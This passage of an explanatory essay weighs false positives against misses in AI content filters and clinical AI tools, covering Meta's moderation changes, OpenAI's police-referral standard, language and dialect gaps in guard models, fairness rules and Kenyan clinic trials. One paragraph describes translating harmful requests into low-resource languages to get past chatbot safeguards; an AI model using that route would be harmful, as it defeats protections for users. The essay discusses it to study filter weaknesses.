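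A company that removes fewer posts will also make fewer mistakes, even if its accuracy doesn't improve. Meta's later figures allow a rough estimate of how many correct removals it gave up. Suppose 85 of every 100 removals in the US were right in late 2024, and precision then rose to 91%, the figure Meta reported for Facebook worldwide in the first half of 2026. For mistakes to fall by 75%, from 15 to just under 4, total removals would have to fall from 100 to about 42, of which 38 would be right. Meta would have given up 47 correct removals to avoid 11 wrong ones. That makes sense only if a wrongful removal is at least four times as bad as leaving up a post that breaks the rules.

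This trade-off is the reverse of the health chatbot's, where a miss is much worse than a false positive. It could still be reasonable for mild insults, and Meta didn't intend it to apply to terrorism or child exploitation. The estimate is also very uncertain. It combines American and worldwide figures, and Meta dropped some of its rules on topics such as immigration and gender at the same time, so some of the 47 posts would no longer break any rule.

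#### Did users see more harmful content?

Meta reported little change in the prevalence of most types of harmful content, measured as a share of views. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception.

| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
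| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and workflows for the reviewers who label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months, but the table doesn't show that the higher cut-offs caused it. The first rise is the best evidence of a trade-off, because Meta attributed part of it to its work to reduce mistakes. The later figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because reviewers changed how they labelled samples. The fall in late 2025 suggests that better detection can reverse some of the damage. Adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook also fell, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to its use of large language models.

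Steady prevalence in other categories is somewhat reassuring, but filters may still be missing more posts than before. Those posts may add little to prevalence because each gets few views, as an insult aimed at one person often does. Narrowing the rules also lowers measured prevalence without changing what anyone sees.

The choice of denominator also affects how the mistakes look. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that about one in ten removals was wrong, and that fewer than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content were removed in error. Both figures describe the same mistakes, but the second looks much better because nearly all posts are harmless. Averages can also hide short failures. In the following quarter, Meta reported that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period.

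The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, criticised how the company made the change. According to the board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, Meta announced the change "hastily", departed from its regular procedure, and did not say publicly whether it had first examined the effects on human rights. The board asked Meta to assess whether reducing automated detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in crisis.

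The board's cases show that the harm from missing a post can rise suddenly. It ordered Meta to remove three posts that advocated violence against immigrants and Muslims during the UK riots of summer 2024. Meta had activated its crisis measures too late for all three. These misses happened before the new policy, so they aren't evidence against it, but a company that automatically acts on fewer posts has more need to tighten its cut-offs quickly when violence starts.

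Waiting for reports also moves work from the company to the people its users attack. The digital rights organisation SMEX describes a woman journalist whom another user had targeted. Automated moderation and user reports both failed, and she had to use her contacts at Meta, which most victims don't have, to get someone to review the content. One case doesn't show how often this happens.

### OpenAI's standard for telling the police

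On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge killed two members of her family at home and six people at a school, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported, and OpenAI confirmed, that the company had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered both a ban and a referral. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

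The filter therefore worked, and the miss came later, when people applied a second, much higher cut-off. OpenAI's standard for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company judged that the account didn't meet it. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, that some wanted to contact the police, and that the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that sues technology companies, so it isn't a neutral source, but its version is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it considered a referral.

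O'Leary describes looser criteria that OpenAI developed with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers can now refer a case even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date, because someone planning violence may not tell a chatbot those details. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the June 2025 account. The company still describes its standard as imminent and credible risk, so the change is in how much evidence reviewers need to consider it met.

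OpenAI had begun this work several months before the letter, so the first changes probably came before the attack. O'Leary doesn't mention anyone rechecking the accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. An operator that loosens such a rule could search its past decisions for cases that would now qualify, starting with the most serious.

The ban achieved little because the attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after police released her name. The company has promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, and to periodically review the cut-offs its automated systems use for violence.

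Whether the looser standard is better depends on how many innocent people get referred to the police. In another invented example, OpenAI bans 10,000 users a year for violent content, and five of them will attack someone. It refers 100 of the banned users to the police under the old standard, including one future attacker, and 2,000 under the new one, including four. The extra 1,900 referrals include three future attackers and 1,897 people who would never have hurt anyone. If the police stop one of those three, the new standard is worthwhile only if preventing one attack justifies 1,897 needless referrals.

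Many people would accept unnecessary police referrals to prevent a mass shooting if a referral usually meant a phone call, but fewer would if it often meant armed officers arriving at the home of someone in a mental health crisis. Police time is also limited, so a large number of weak referrals could cause officers to miss the strong ones. In the letter, O'Leary acknowledges the conflict between privacy and safety but doesn't say how many referrals were made or estimate how many were unnecessary.

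The case for loosening the "imminent and credible" standard would have been strong even without the attack. The phrase suggests a fairly high probability, and the break-even probability for mass murder is likely to be much lower. The attack alone doesn't prove that the old standard was wrong, since any standard short of reporting everyone will miss somebody.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

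### Visible errors and unstated cost ratios

Much of the pressure on these companies came from visible errors. Amazon's report led to a government order, Fable users got a notice each time the model switched, and people whose posts Meta removed could complain. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to explain itself. Unreported errors don't create this pressure, and someone who gets a needless visit from the police may not learn that a chatbot company prompted it. If companies respond mainly to complaints, their cut-offs will come to favour the people best placed to complain.

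The three companies didn't give a cost ratio in any of the announcements, reports and letters explaining these changes. Anthropic came closest by saying that misuse could be catastrophic, but it didn't say how many blocked biology questions would be too many. Google DeepMind's researchers published the weights behind the cut-offs for their cyberattack probes, so companies don't always need to keep this information secret.

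Companies have understandable reasons to stay vague. Stating how many users they would inconvenience to prevent one death would invite headlines, and publishing detailed miss rates could help attackers find weaknesses in the filters. But these reasons don't cover everything they withhold. Anthropic could publish the false positive rates it already uses to rank its categories, and OpenAI could publish how many users it refers to the police each year and how many of those referrals the police found useful.

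## Who bears the errors

Companies mostly publish average error rates, and a good average can hide poor protection for one group. Suppose the invented chatbot gets 90,000 of its daily messages in a language its filter handles well and 10,000 in one it handles badly. In each language, 0.2% of messages are harmful. The table splits the middle setting's results by language, again with invented figures.

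| | Well-supported language | Poorly supported language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 50% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0.9% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Harms caught | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Harms missed | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| False positives | 808 | 190 | 998 |
| Precision | about 16% | 5% | about 14% |

The totals are the same as before, but the smaller language has 10% of the traffic, 19% of the false positives and 25% of the missed harms. If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false positive, errors do almost three times as much damage per message in the smaller language as in the larger one.

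An ordinary audit would probably not reveal this. Of 1,000 unflagged messages chosen at random, only about 99 would be in the smaller language, and there is about a 10% chance that at least one of those would be harmful. The operator has to sample each language separately.

### Gaps between languages

Researchers have found gaps at least this large in real filters. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. One part of the test used 600 prompts from English safety tests, which were machine-translated and then corrected by native speakers. Meta's LlamaGuard-4 filter wrongly flagged 9.2% of the harmless prompts in English and 45.4% in Tamil. Its F1 score fell only from 79.4% to 73.1%, so an operator who compared F1 scores would have missed most of the problem.

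OpenAI's moderation service failed in the opposite way. It flagged nothing in Burmese, so its false positive rate there was zero. It also ranked the Burmese prompts no better than chance, so a different cut-off wouldn't have helped. *BabelSafe* (2026), another multilingual test, avoids rewarding this kind of failure by highlighting low false positive rates only for filters that catch at least half the harmful items.

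The choice of cut-off may explain some of the poor results. For two of the filters that Tasawong and colleagues examined, F1 was highest at a cut-off near 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5, so an operator who keeps the default may get worse results than the filter can give. But 0.1 isn't a safe default either, because around half of the test prompts were harmful, far more than in ordinary traffic. To choose a cut-off, the operator needs a labelled sample of its own traffic in each language.

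Filters also lack local knowledge. Another part of the test contains requests for content that breaks local norms, such as instructions for violating the traditions of giving alms to monks in Myanmar. The filters scored about 36 points lower on average on these requests than on the general ones, in both English and local languages. Part of the drop occurs because the score falls automatically when fewer of the items are harmful. Some cases were also hard for people, and annotators disagreed about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe. Instructions alone did little to help. In local languages, telling models to consider local norms raised the score of a model trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text by 7.3 points but slightly lowered the scores of GPT-4o and a Llama model.

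A filter built for many languages can still perform poorly in one of them. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a filter that missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi. It missed about 7% overall in a test that covers 17 languages equally. By these figures, Hindi accounted for 6% of the test and about 17% of the misses.

Several of these studies report both kinds of error, which is essential. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five filters in eleven languages on two sets of difficult cases. One set has harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. The other has hateful statements without slurs or swearing. The table gives results for two of the filters.

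| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both filters missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. They also had their lowest false positive rate in Hindi, so someone who looked only at that rate would think Hindi speakers got the best treatment. Of the eleven languages, Arabic had PolyGuard's highest false positive rate and second-highest miss rate.

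A larger model didn't close the gap. Moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard model to the 8B one raised the average AUROC from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and not at all in Hindi. These error rates are much higher than an operator would see in ordinary traffic, because the cases are deliberately difficult and the filters were designed for chatbot requests. Sabadin and colleagues all work for or advise a company that develops moderation systems, but they didn't test its products.

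Some language will always have the worst measured error rate, even if a filter serves them all equally. With ten languages, a true error rate of 10% in each and 100 test cases per language, chance alone produces an average gap of 9 points between the best and worst. To detect one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest, a tester needs about 200 cases per language. The 8B model's 69-point gap in missed hate was real, since chance would produce about 24 points, but its 11-point gap in false positives was no larger than chance would produce.

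Protection can be worse in English than in less common languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) studied how often chatbots without separate filters complied with harmful requests. Of 61 model configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. An operator therefore has to measure the gap between languages before trying to correct it.

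Weak protection in one language can also endanger people who don't speak it, because an attacker can translate a request into that language. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful requests into languages with little training data raised their success rate from under 1% to 79%. Current models may do better, but attackers still have an incentive to look for the least protected language.

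### Gaps between dialects

Filters can also treat dialects of the same language differently. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Some of the bias came from the annotators who labelled the data. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them its likely dialect. In a later study, annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate African American English as more toxic and anti-Black language as less toxic. A filter trained on their labels would wrongly flag Black people's posts and miss abuse aimed at them.

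The problem persists in at least some newer tests. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a popular toxicity model gave African American English an average score 1.8 times as high as it gave standard American English. How many more people a filter would block depends on how many of the higher scores cross the cut-off, which can't be calculated from that ratio. Ghimire built an interactive tool that lets users move the cut-off and see how a seemingly neutral rule leads to unequal treatment.

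The text filters of image generators seem to have learned to associate particular dialects with harm, rather than reacting badly to any unfamiliar text. *Not Safe for All* (2026) compares dialect grammar with random typos that change a prompt to a similar degree. The typos made almost no difference to the filters' error rates, while several dialects changed them substantially. Indian English, which is also nonstandard, had little effect. More training text won't fix the problem if its labels reflect the same prejudice.

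The bias can also enter before anyone adds a filter. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. These models matched human preferences 4% less often, on average, when the text was in African American Language.

### Reviewers who can read the message

Human review can make up for a weak filter if the operator has reviewers who understand the language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* uses companies' disclosures under EU law to compare the number of moderators in each language with the volume of posts. According to The Media Leader, the study found that X has 9% as many moderators per post in Portuguese as in English, and 7% as many in Arabic and Spanish. YouTube has more moderators per post in most of the other languages it covers than in English, so the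 imbalance on X isn't inevitable.

These comparisons are only as reliable as the companies' data. Trujillo and colleagues found problems in the transparency data of all eight platforms they examined. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated what such staffing means for users. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. The researchers simulated moderators who read the tweets with the highest combined scores for predicted hate and early engagement. With the staff numbers that Twitter had reported, moderation would have meaningfully reduced people's exposure to hate in English, French and German. Tweets in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have remained "effectively unmoderated". The simulation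 probably assumes slower reviews than platforms manage, so actual protection may have been better.

Equal staffing per post wouldn't have equalised protection either. About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most exposure in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many, partly because the available filters ranked Arabic tweets less well.

Reviewers may also speak a post's language but not know its dialect well. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, interviewed moderators and users of Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation. Companies asked Tunisian moderators to review posts from the Gulf, whose dialects they knew less well. Kenyans reviewed most Kiswahili posts, including those from Tanzania, because contractors hired locally to avoid visas. Moderators said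 they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves about 30 to 40 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift.

Elswah and colleagues also surveyed 562 frequent social media users. Among Tamil speakers, 58% said a platform had removed or restricted their posts, compared with 22% of Kiswahili speakers. Some of those posts may have broken the rules, so these figures aren't false positive rates. Some Quechua speakers posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often left Quechua posts unmoderated.

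### Three fairness rules

An operator that finds a gap has to decide what equal treatment means. It could use the same break-even probability for everyone, which is about 1% if missing a harmful request is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. This rule minimises the total harm from errors. It also gives an injury the same weight whatever the person's language, and does the same for a blocked question.

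The same break-even probability can correspond to different cut-off scores in different languages. A toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested typically gave harmless cases a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A cut-off of 0.5 would let most of the harmless French cases through and block most of the Portuguese ones. The operator has to calibrate the scores in each language before applying the same break-even probability to both. Error rates will still differ if the filter is better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones in one of the languages.

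Some would instead require equal error rates, meaning the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in every group. Someone with an innocent question would then have the same chance of being blocked whatever language they used. Others would require equal precision, so that a flag is equally likely to be correct in every group. Equal precision matters most when a flag can lead to a ban or a call to the police.

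When harm is more common in one group than another, a filter cannot have both equal error rates and equal precision across the groups, except in narrow cases such as perfect prediction. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) prove versions of this result. It follows from Bayes' rule, because precision depends on how common harm is as well as on the two error rates.

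Suppose the chatbot's filter had a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% in both languages, but 0.6% of messages were harmful in the first language and 0.2% in the second. Precision would be about 33% in the first and 14% in the second. To lower precision in the first language to 14% without changing sensitivity, the operator would have to raise its false positive rate to 3%. Innocent users of the first language would then be three times as likely to be blocked as innocent users of the second.

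The operator should also check whether the prevalence of harm really differs between groups. If annotators mistake a dialect for abuse, harm will appear more common among its speakers, and the filter's false positives will look like correct flags.

In the main example, prevalence is the same in both languages, so a filter that worked equally well in both could satisfy all three rules. The actual filter performs worse in one language, and each shortcut to equality has a drawback. The table shows the daily changes from the middle setting, using invented error rates for the new cut-offs.

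| Goal | Change | Harms missed | False positives | Total cost at 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | Make the filter worse in the larger language | +60 | +898 | +6,898 |
| Equal precision | Raise the cut-off in the smaller language | +5 | −163 | +337 |
| Equal sensitivity | Lower the cut-off in the smaller language | −7 | +1,008 | +341 |

The operator could equalize error rates by ignoring the filter's decision on 42% of messages in the larger language and flagging about 3% of those at random. Sensitivity there would fall to 50% and the false positive rate would rise to 1.9%, the same as in the smaller language, but nobody in the smaller group would be any safer. Philosophers call this "levelling down", and it's a strong reason not to treat equal error rates as a goal in themselves.

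Equal precision would leave speakers of the smaller language with less protection than they have now, because the filter would catch only 5 of their 20 harmful messages. Equal sensitivity would catch more, but it would block about 150 more harmless messages for each extra catch. If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false positive, this would make the smaller group worse off overall. Giving that group extra weight wouldn't change the result if its members bear both kinds of error, since the weight would multiply the gain and the loss equally.

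A better filter for the smaller language avoids these trade-offs. If it matched the filter for the larger language, it would catch about 7 more harmful messages a day and block 100 fewer harmless ones. At 0.02 DALYs per missed harm and Kenya's threshold of $612 per DALY, the extra catches alone would justify spending about $30,000 a year on better training data. Equal error rates are therefore more useful as a guide to where to spend money than as a rule for setting cut-offs.

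### Weighing equality against total protection

An operator that can't afford a better filter may have to choose between preventing more harm in total and sharing protection more equally. Health economists face this choice when a programme mainly helps people who are already healthier. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis estimates both a programme's total effect and its effect on each group. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Asaria, Griffin and Cookson, 2015) explains the method using England's bowel cancer screening programme.

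The analyst starts with how many years of healthy life each group can expect and estimates how each option would change that number. This includes the health each group loses when the option takes money from other care. Someone then has to decide which differences between groups are unfair. For example, they might object to a gap between rich and poor areas but accept one between men and women. If one option produces more health and less inequality than another, the choice is easy. Otherwise, the analyst needs to know how much total health people would give up for a more equal distribution.

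In the screening example, 73% of women in the least deprived areas returned their test kits, compared with 38% of men in the most deprived areas with many residents of South Asian origin. The health service could send everyone a cheap reminder, raising uptake by 6 percentage points. It could instead send a more expensive reminder only to deprived areas and those with many South Asian residents, raising uptake there by 12 points. The universal reminder would gain 1,000 more QALYs per million people, but the targeted one would leave a smaller gap.

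Asaria and colleagues compare the two using a formula that converts an unequal distribution into an equally good equal one:

*equivalent equal health = (average of health^(1 − ε))^(1 ÷ (1 − ε))*

The parameter ε measures aversion to inequality. At zero, the formula gives the ordinary average. As ε rises, the result moves towards the health of the worst-off group. (The formula needs a slightly different form when ε is exactly 1.) The targeted reminder is better when ε is above about 8. *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* estimated the public's value at 10.95, which favours the targeted reminder.

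This parameter implies an equity weight, a multiplier that counts a benefit to one group for more than the same benefit to another. For a small gain, the weight is the healthier group's health divided by the less healthy group's, with the result raised to the power of ε. Men in England's least deprived areas could expect about 72 healthy years, and those in the most deprived about 60. At the English estimate of ε, an extra healthy year for men in the most deprived areas counts for about seven times as much as one for men in the least deprived. *The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment* notes that the United States has no established value and earlier research suggests 0.5 to 3. Those values would give a weight of only 1.1 to 1.7 for the same two groups.

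The results also depend on who loses when money is redirected. Asaria and colleagues assumed, without evidence, that everyone shares the loss equally. When they assigned the whole loss to the least healthy group and set ε at 7, screening without a reminder was better than screening with either kind of reminder. Having no screening at all was the most equal option on every measure, because healthier groups were more likely to take part. Switching off the chatbot's filter would similarly make its sensitivity equal in both languages, because it would be zero in each.

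#### Moving 100 reviews

Suppose the chatbot's operator stops blocking automatically and sends flags to its reviewers, who can read 600 a day. Moving 100 reviews from the larger language group to the smaller one would lose 8 catches and gain 5, again with invented numbers. The total would fall by 3 catches a day, or about 22 DALYs a year. The move is justified if preventing a harm in the smaller group counts for more than 1.6 times as much as preventing one in the larger group (8 ÷ 5).

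If the two groups could expect 60 and 72 healthy years, like the English men, a weight of 1.6 would correspond to an ε of about 2.6. The English estimate would strongly support the move. The American range includes values above and below 2.6, so the operator couldn't settle the question by citing the literature.

The operator may have a reason to move the reviews even without an equity weight. People who speak the smaller language may live further from a hospital or have fewer other sources of advice, so the same bad answer may harm them more. If a missed harm causes them a loss of 0.032 DALYs instead of 0.02, the health gained by moving the reviews equals the health lost. The operator should measure this difference before adding a weight for disadvantage, or it may count the same disadvantage twice.

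Hiring more reviewers could also avoid the conflict. Another 100 reviews in the smaller language would cost $50 and catch 5 harms, or $500 per DALY averted. That meets Kenya's threshold, and nobody in the larger group would lose protection.

Published analyses of this kind may make health programmes look fairer than they are. Cookson, Griffin and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Comes of Age*, discuss a review of 54 studies, of which 78% found that a health programme reduced unfair inequality and only 6% found that it increased it. They suggest that publication bias may be one reason. A company could similarly publish error rates only for the languages where its filter does well.

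### Who may set the weights

Asaria and colleagues leave the choice of weight to decision-makers and show how the best option changes with it. A health ministry has some claim to make that choice, because it answers to voters and can ask them what they want. *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research* cites a review of public attitudes in which most respondents would give up some total health for a more equal distribution.

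A chatbot company has a weaker claim to choose the weight. Nobody elected it, and it may prefer a low weight if speakers of the smaller language bring in less revenue. A survey of its users would be biased too, since most of them would be in the group that stands to lose reviews. The company could instead publish its error rates by language and the terms of the trade-off (eight catches for five), and consult people from both groups before deciding. A regulator could require this.

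Members of a group that an operator consults may disagree with each other. Moderators interviewed by Elswah and colleagues said that TikTok removed a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allowed the same video from Tunisia. Local rules may match what most people in a region expect, but they can silence those who want the rules to change. An operator that measures errors against local norms will count such a removal as correct.

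Some people would object to setting equity weights at all, because an injury is just as bad whichever language the injured person speaks. A weight of 1.6 for one group gives people in the other group less protection because of their language. Language is also a crude sign of disadvantage. The smaller group may include wealthy professionals, and the larger group may include many people who can't afford a doctor.

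Supporters often reply, correctly, that refusing to choose a weight amounts to choosing 1. This doesn't refute the objection, because a weight of 1 rests on the principle that everyone's injury counts the same. The stronger reply is that many operators don't follow this principle. If moving 100 reviews would gain 10 catches in the smaller language and lose 8 in the larger one, an operator that doesn't move them is giving the smaller group a weight below 0.8. Operators should correct imbalances like this first, since doing so prevents more harm and needs no agreement about equality.

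An operator that rejects weights could instead set a minimum standard, such as a sensitivity of at least 70% in every language it supports. A minimum avoids levelling down, because the operator can't meet it by making the filter worse for someone else. But it can backfire if the operator responds by withdrawing the service. Closing the chatbot to speakers of the smaller language would prevent 10 missed harms a day and refuse about 9,800 more harmless messages. Those speakers would be better off only if a missed harm were more than about 980 times as bad as a refused harmless message.

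## What clinics in Kenya and Rwanda show

Judging an error rate requires knowing what people would have had instead. A tool that misses 10% of serious illnesses is worse than a specialist who misses 5%, but better than an overstretched clinic that misses 20%. Researchers in Kenya and Rwanda have compared AI advice with the care patients there are likely to get, in written tests and in working clinics.

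The harm from a filter's errors also depends on what other help users can get. If the hypothetical health chatbot blocks a harmless question, a user who can phone a nurse loses a few minutes, while one who lives a day's walk from a clinic may get no advice at all. Suppose the second user loses ten times as much. If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a wrongly blocked question for the first user, that ratio falls to 10 for the second, and the best setting changes from middle to lax. A missed harm may also do more damage to someone who can't reach a hospital, which would raise the ratio again, so the operator has to estimate both effects.

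### Errors that a tool causes and prevents

In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) sort decisions by whether a person would have been right with AI and whether they would have been right without it. Their main example is a clinician looking for cancer in scans. The table gives their illustrative figures per 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Right either way | Right only with AI | Right only without AI | Wrong either way |
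|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with cancer | 135 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| 800 without cancer | 550 | 90 | 70 | 90 |

With AI, the clinician misses 40 cancers instead of 55 and raises 160 false alarms instead of 180. The clinician finds 25 cancers they would otherwise have missed, but misses 10 they would otherwise have found, so a tool can lower the error rate and still harm some patients.

People are much more likely to notice the 10 cancers missed because of AI than the 25 found because of it. A missed cancer often leads to a review, which may conclude that the clinician would have seen it unaided, but nobody investigates a correct diagnosis. Lehner and Yeo assume that a hospital discovers 80% of the misses that AI causes and 1% of the cancers that only AI helps to find. The hospital would then learn of eight misses and probably none of the extra detections. In their example, AI more than doubles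 the benefit from better decisions, but the values they put on lawsuits and bad publicity leave the hospital about 16% worse off than without AI.

How clinicians use the AI can change this result. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, the clinician accepts the AI's confident findings of cancer but never relies on it to clear a patient. The losses from AI-caused misses almost disappear, and decisions are still better than the AI's alone. In another, the clinician decides first and asks the AI only when unsure, which also benefits patients and the hospital. The Kenyan tool works similarly, with the software checking decisions the clinician has already made.

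### Helpful advice that clinicians ignored

Penda Health is a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a year's internship and then treat patients without a doctor present. In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, a button in its record system that sent the clinician's notes to an AI model and returned advice. By July, the model was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

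In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button. They found safety concerns in 37% of the clinicians' initial records and actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the AI's responses. Some of the AI's mistakes came from unfamiliarity with local practice. It interpreted "FGC", a Kenyan clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, and it flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although normal levels are lower at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

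Clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of visits. They followed harmful advice, at least in part, in 67 of 115 cases (58%). They acted on advice that reduced a risk to the patient in 118 cases, and did not act on helpful advice about a risk in another 362. Agweyu and colleagues put the share of beneficial advice that clinicians acted on at 22%, but it is closer to 25% if it excludes risky records for which the AI offered nothing helpful.

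By these counts, the AI gave helpful advice about a risk roughly four times as often as it gave harmful advice. Among the advice clinicians followed, the ratio was less than two to one. An operator who measured only the quality of the advice would therefore overestimate the tool's benefit.

However, clinicians may not have preferred bad advice. The researchers rechecked the most serious cases and found that most involved an omission, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already entered. A clinician could "follow" such advice by changing nothing, and would probably have made the same mistake without the AI. In Lehner and Yeo's table, such a case belongs under "wrong either way". The study had no comparison group, so the researchers couldn't separate these cases from mistakes that the AI caused. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful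 advice.

### Tuning the alerts

Penda rebuilt the tool so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, which checks the record whenever the clinician finishes a section. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still reject the advice.

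The tool therefore has two cut-offs, one for yellow and one for red. Penda set them with written instructions and examples instead of a numerical score. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, always trigger a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts. Many of these alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too drastic a change in how clinicians worked, so Penda relaxed the rule. It also stopped the tool from asking for tests that its clinics didn't have.

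Some of the interruptions came from when the checks ran, not from the cut-offs. Acknowledging one red alert could trigger a new check of an unfinished section, which produced another red alert. Penda fixed this before the launch. It had also tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. The green tick was useful because without it clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

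Better alerts alone didn't reduce the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda tracked this share for clinicians with access to the tool and, by running it silently, for those without. At first, it was 35–40% in both groups. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians who had access, and showed each of them how their figure compared with others'. Their share fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians without access.

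### Fewer errors in the records

Korom and colleagues compared about 40,000 visits from January to April 2025, after Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. Doctors who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated a sample of 5,666 records. In the first month, before the coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, differences small enough to be due to chance. After that month, the reductions were 16% and 13%.

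These results imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Errors this common are much easier to flag than the rare harmful messages a chatbot filter is meant to catch. When the final alert about treatment was red, 68% of records had a treatment error, compared with 54% for yellow and 34% for green. A red alert thus only about doubled the odds of an error. Doubling the odds would be useless for the chatbot, where one message in 500 is harmful.

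The green figure also means that doctors judged a third of the treatment plans that the tool passed to have errors. But pairs of doctors who rated the same record agreed only modestly on whether it had an error (a kappa of 0.22 for treatment). For choices of tests, the alert colour had no clear relation to the error rate.

Doctors could rate only what clinicians wrote down, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Patients' behaviour can also be a poor guide to quality. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted. OpenAI funded the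 study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to want independent evidence.

The alerts also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. A clinician working without breaks at those speeds would see about a fifth fewer patients with the tool, so the alerts could lengthen waits when a clinic is full. In a later trial, however, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may be avoidable.

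### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which measured what happened to patients. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned the tool to 52 of the officers. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death.

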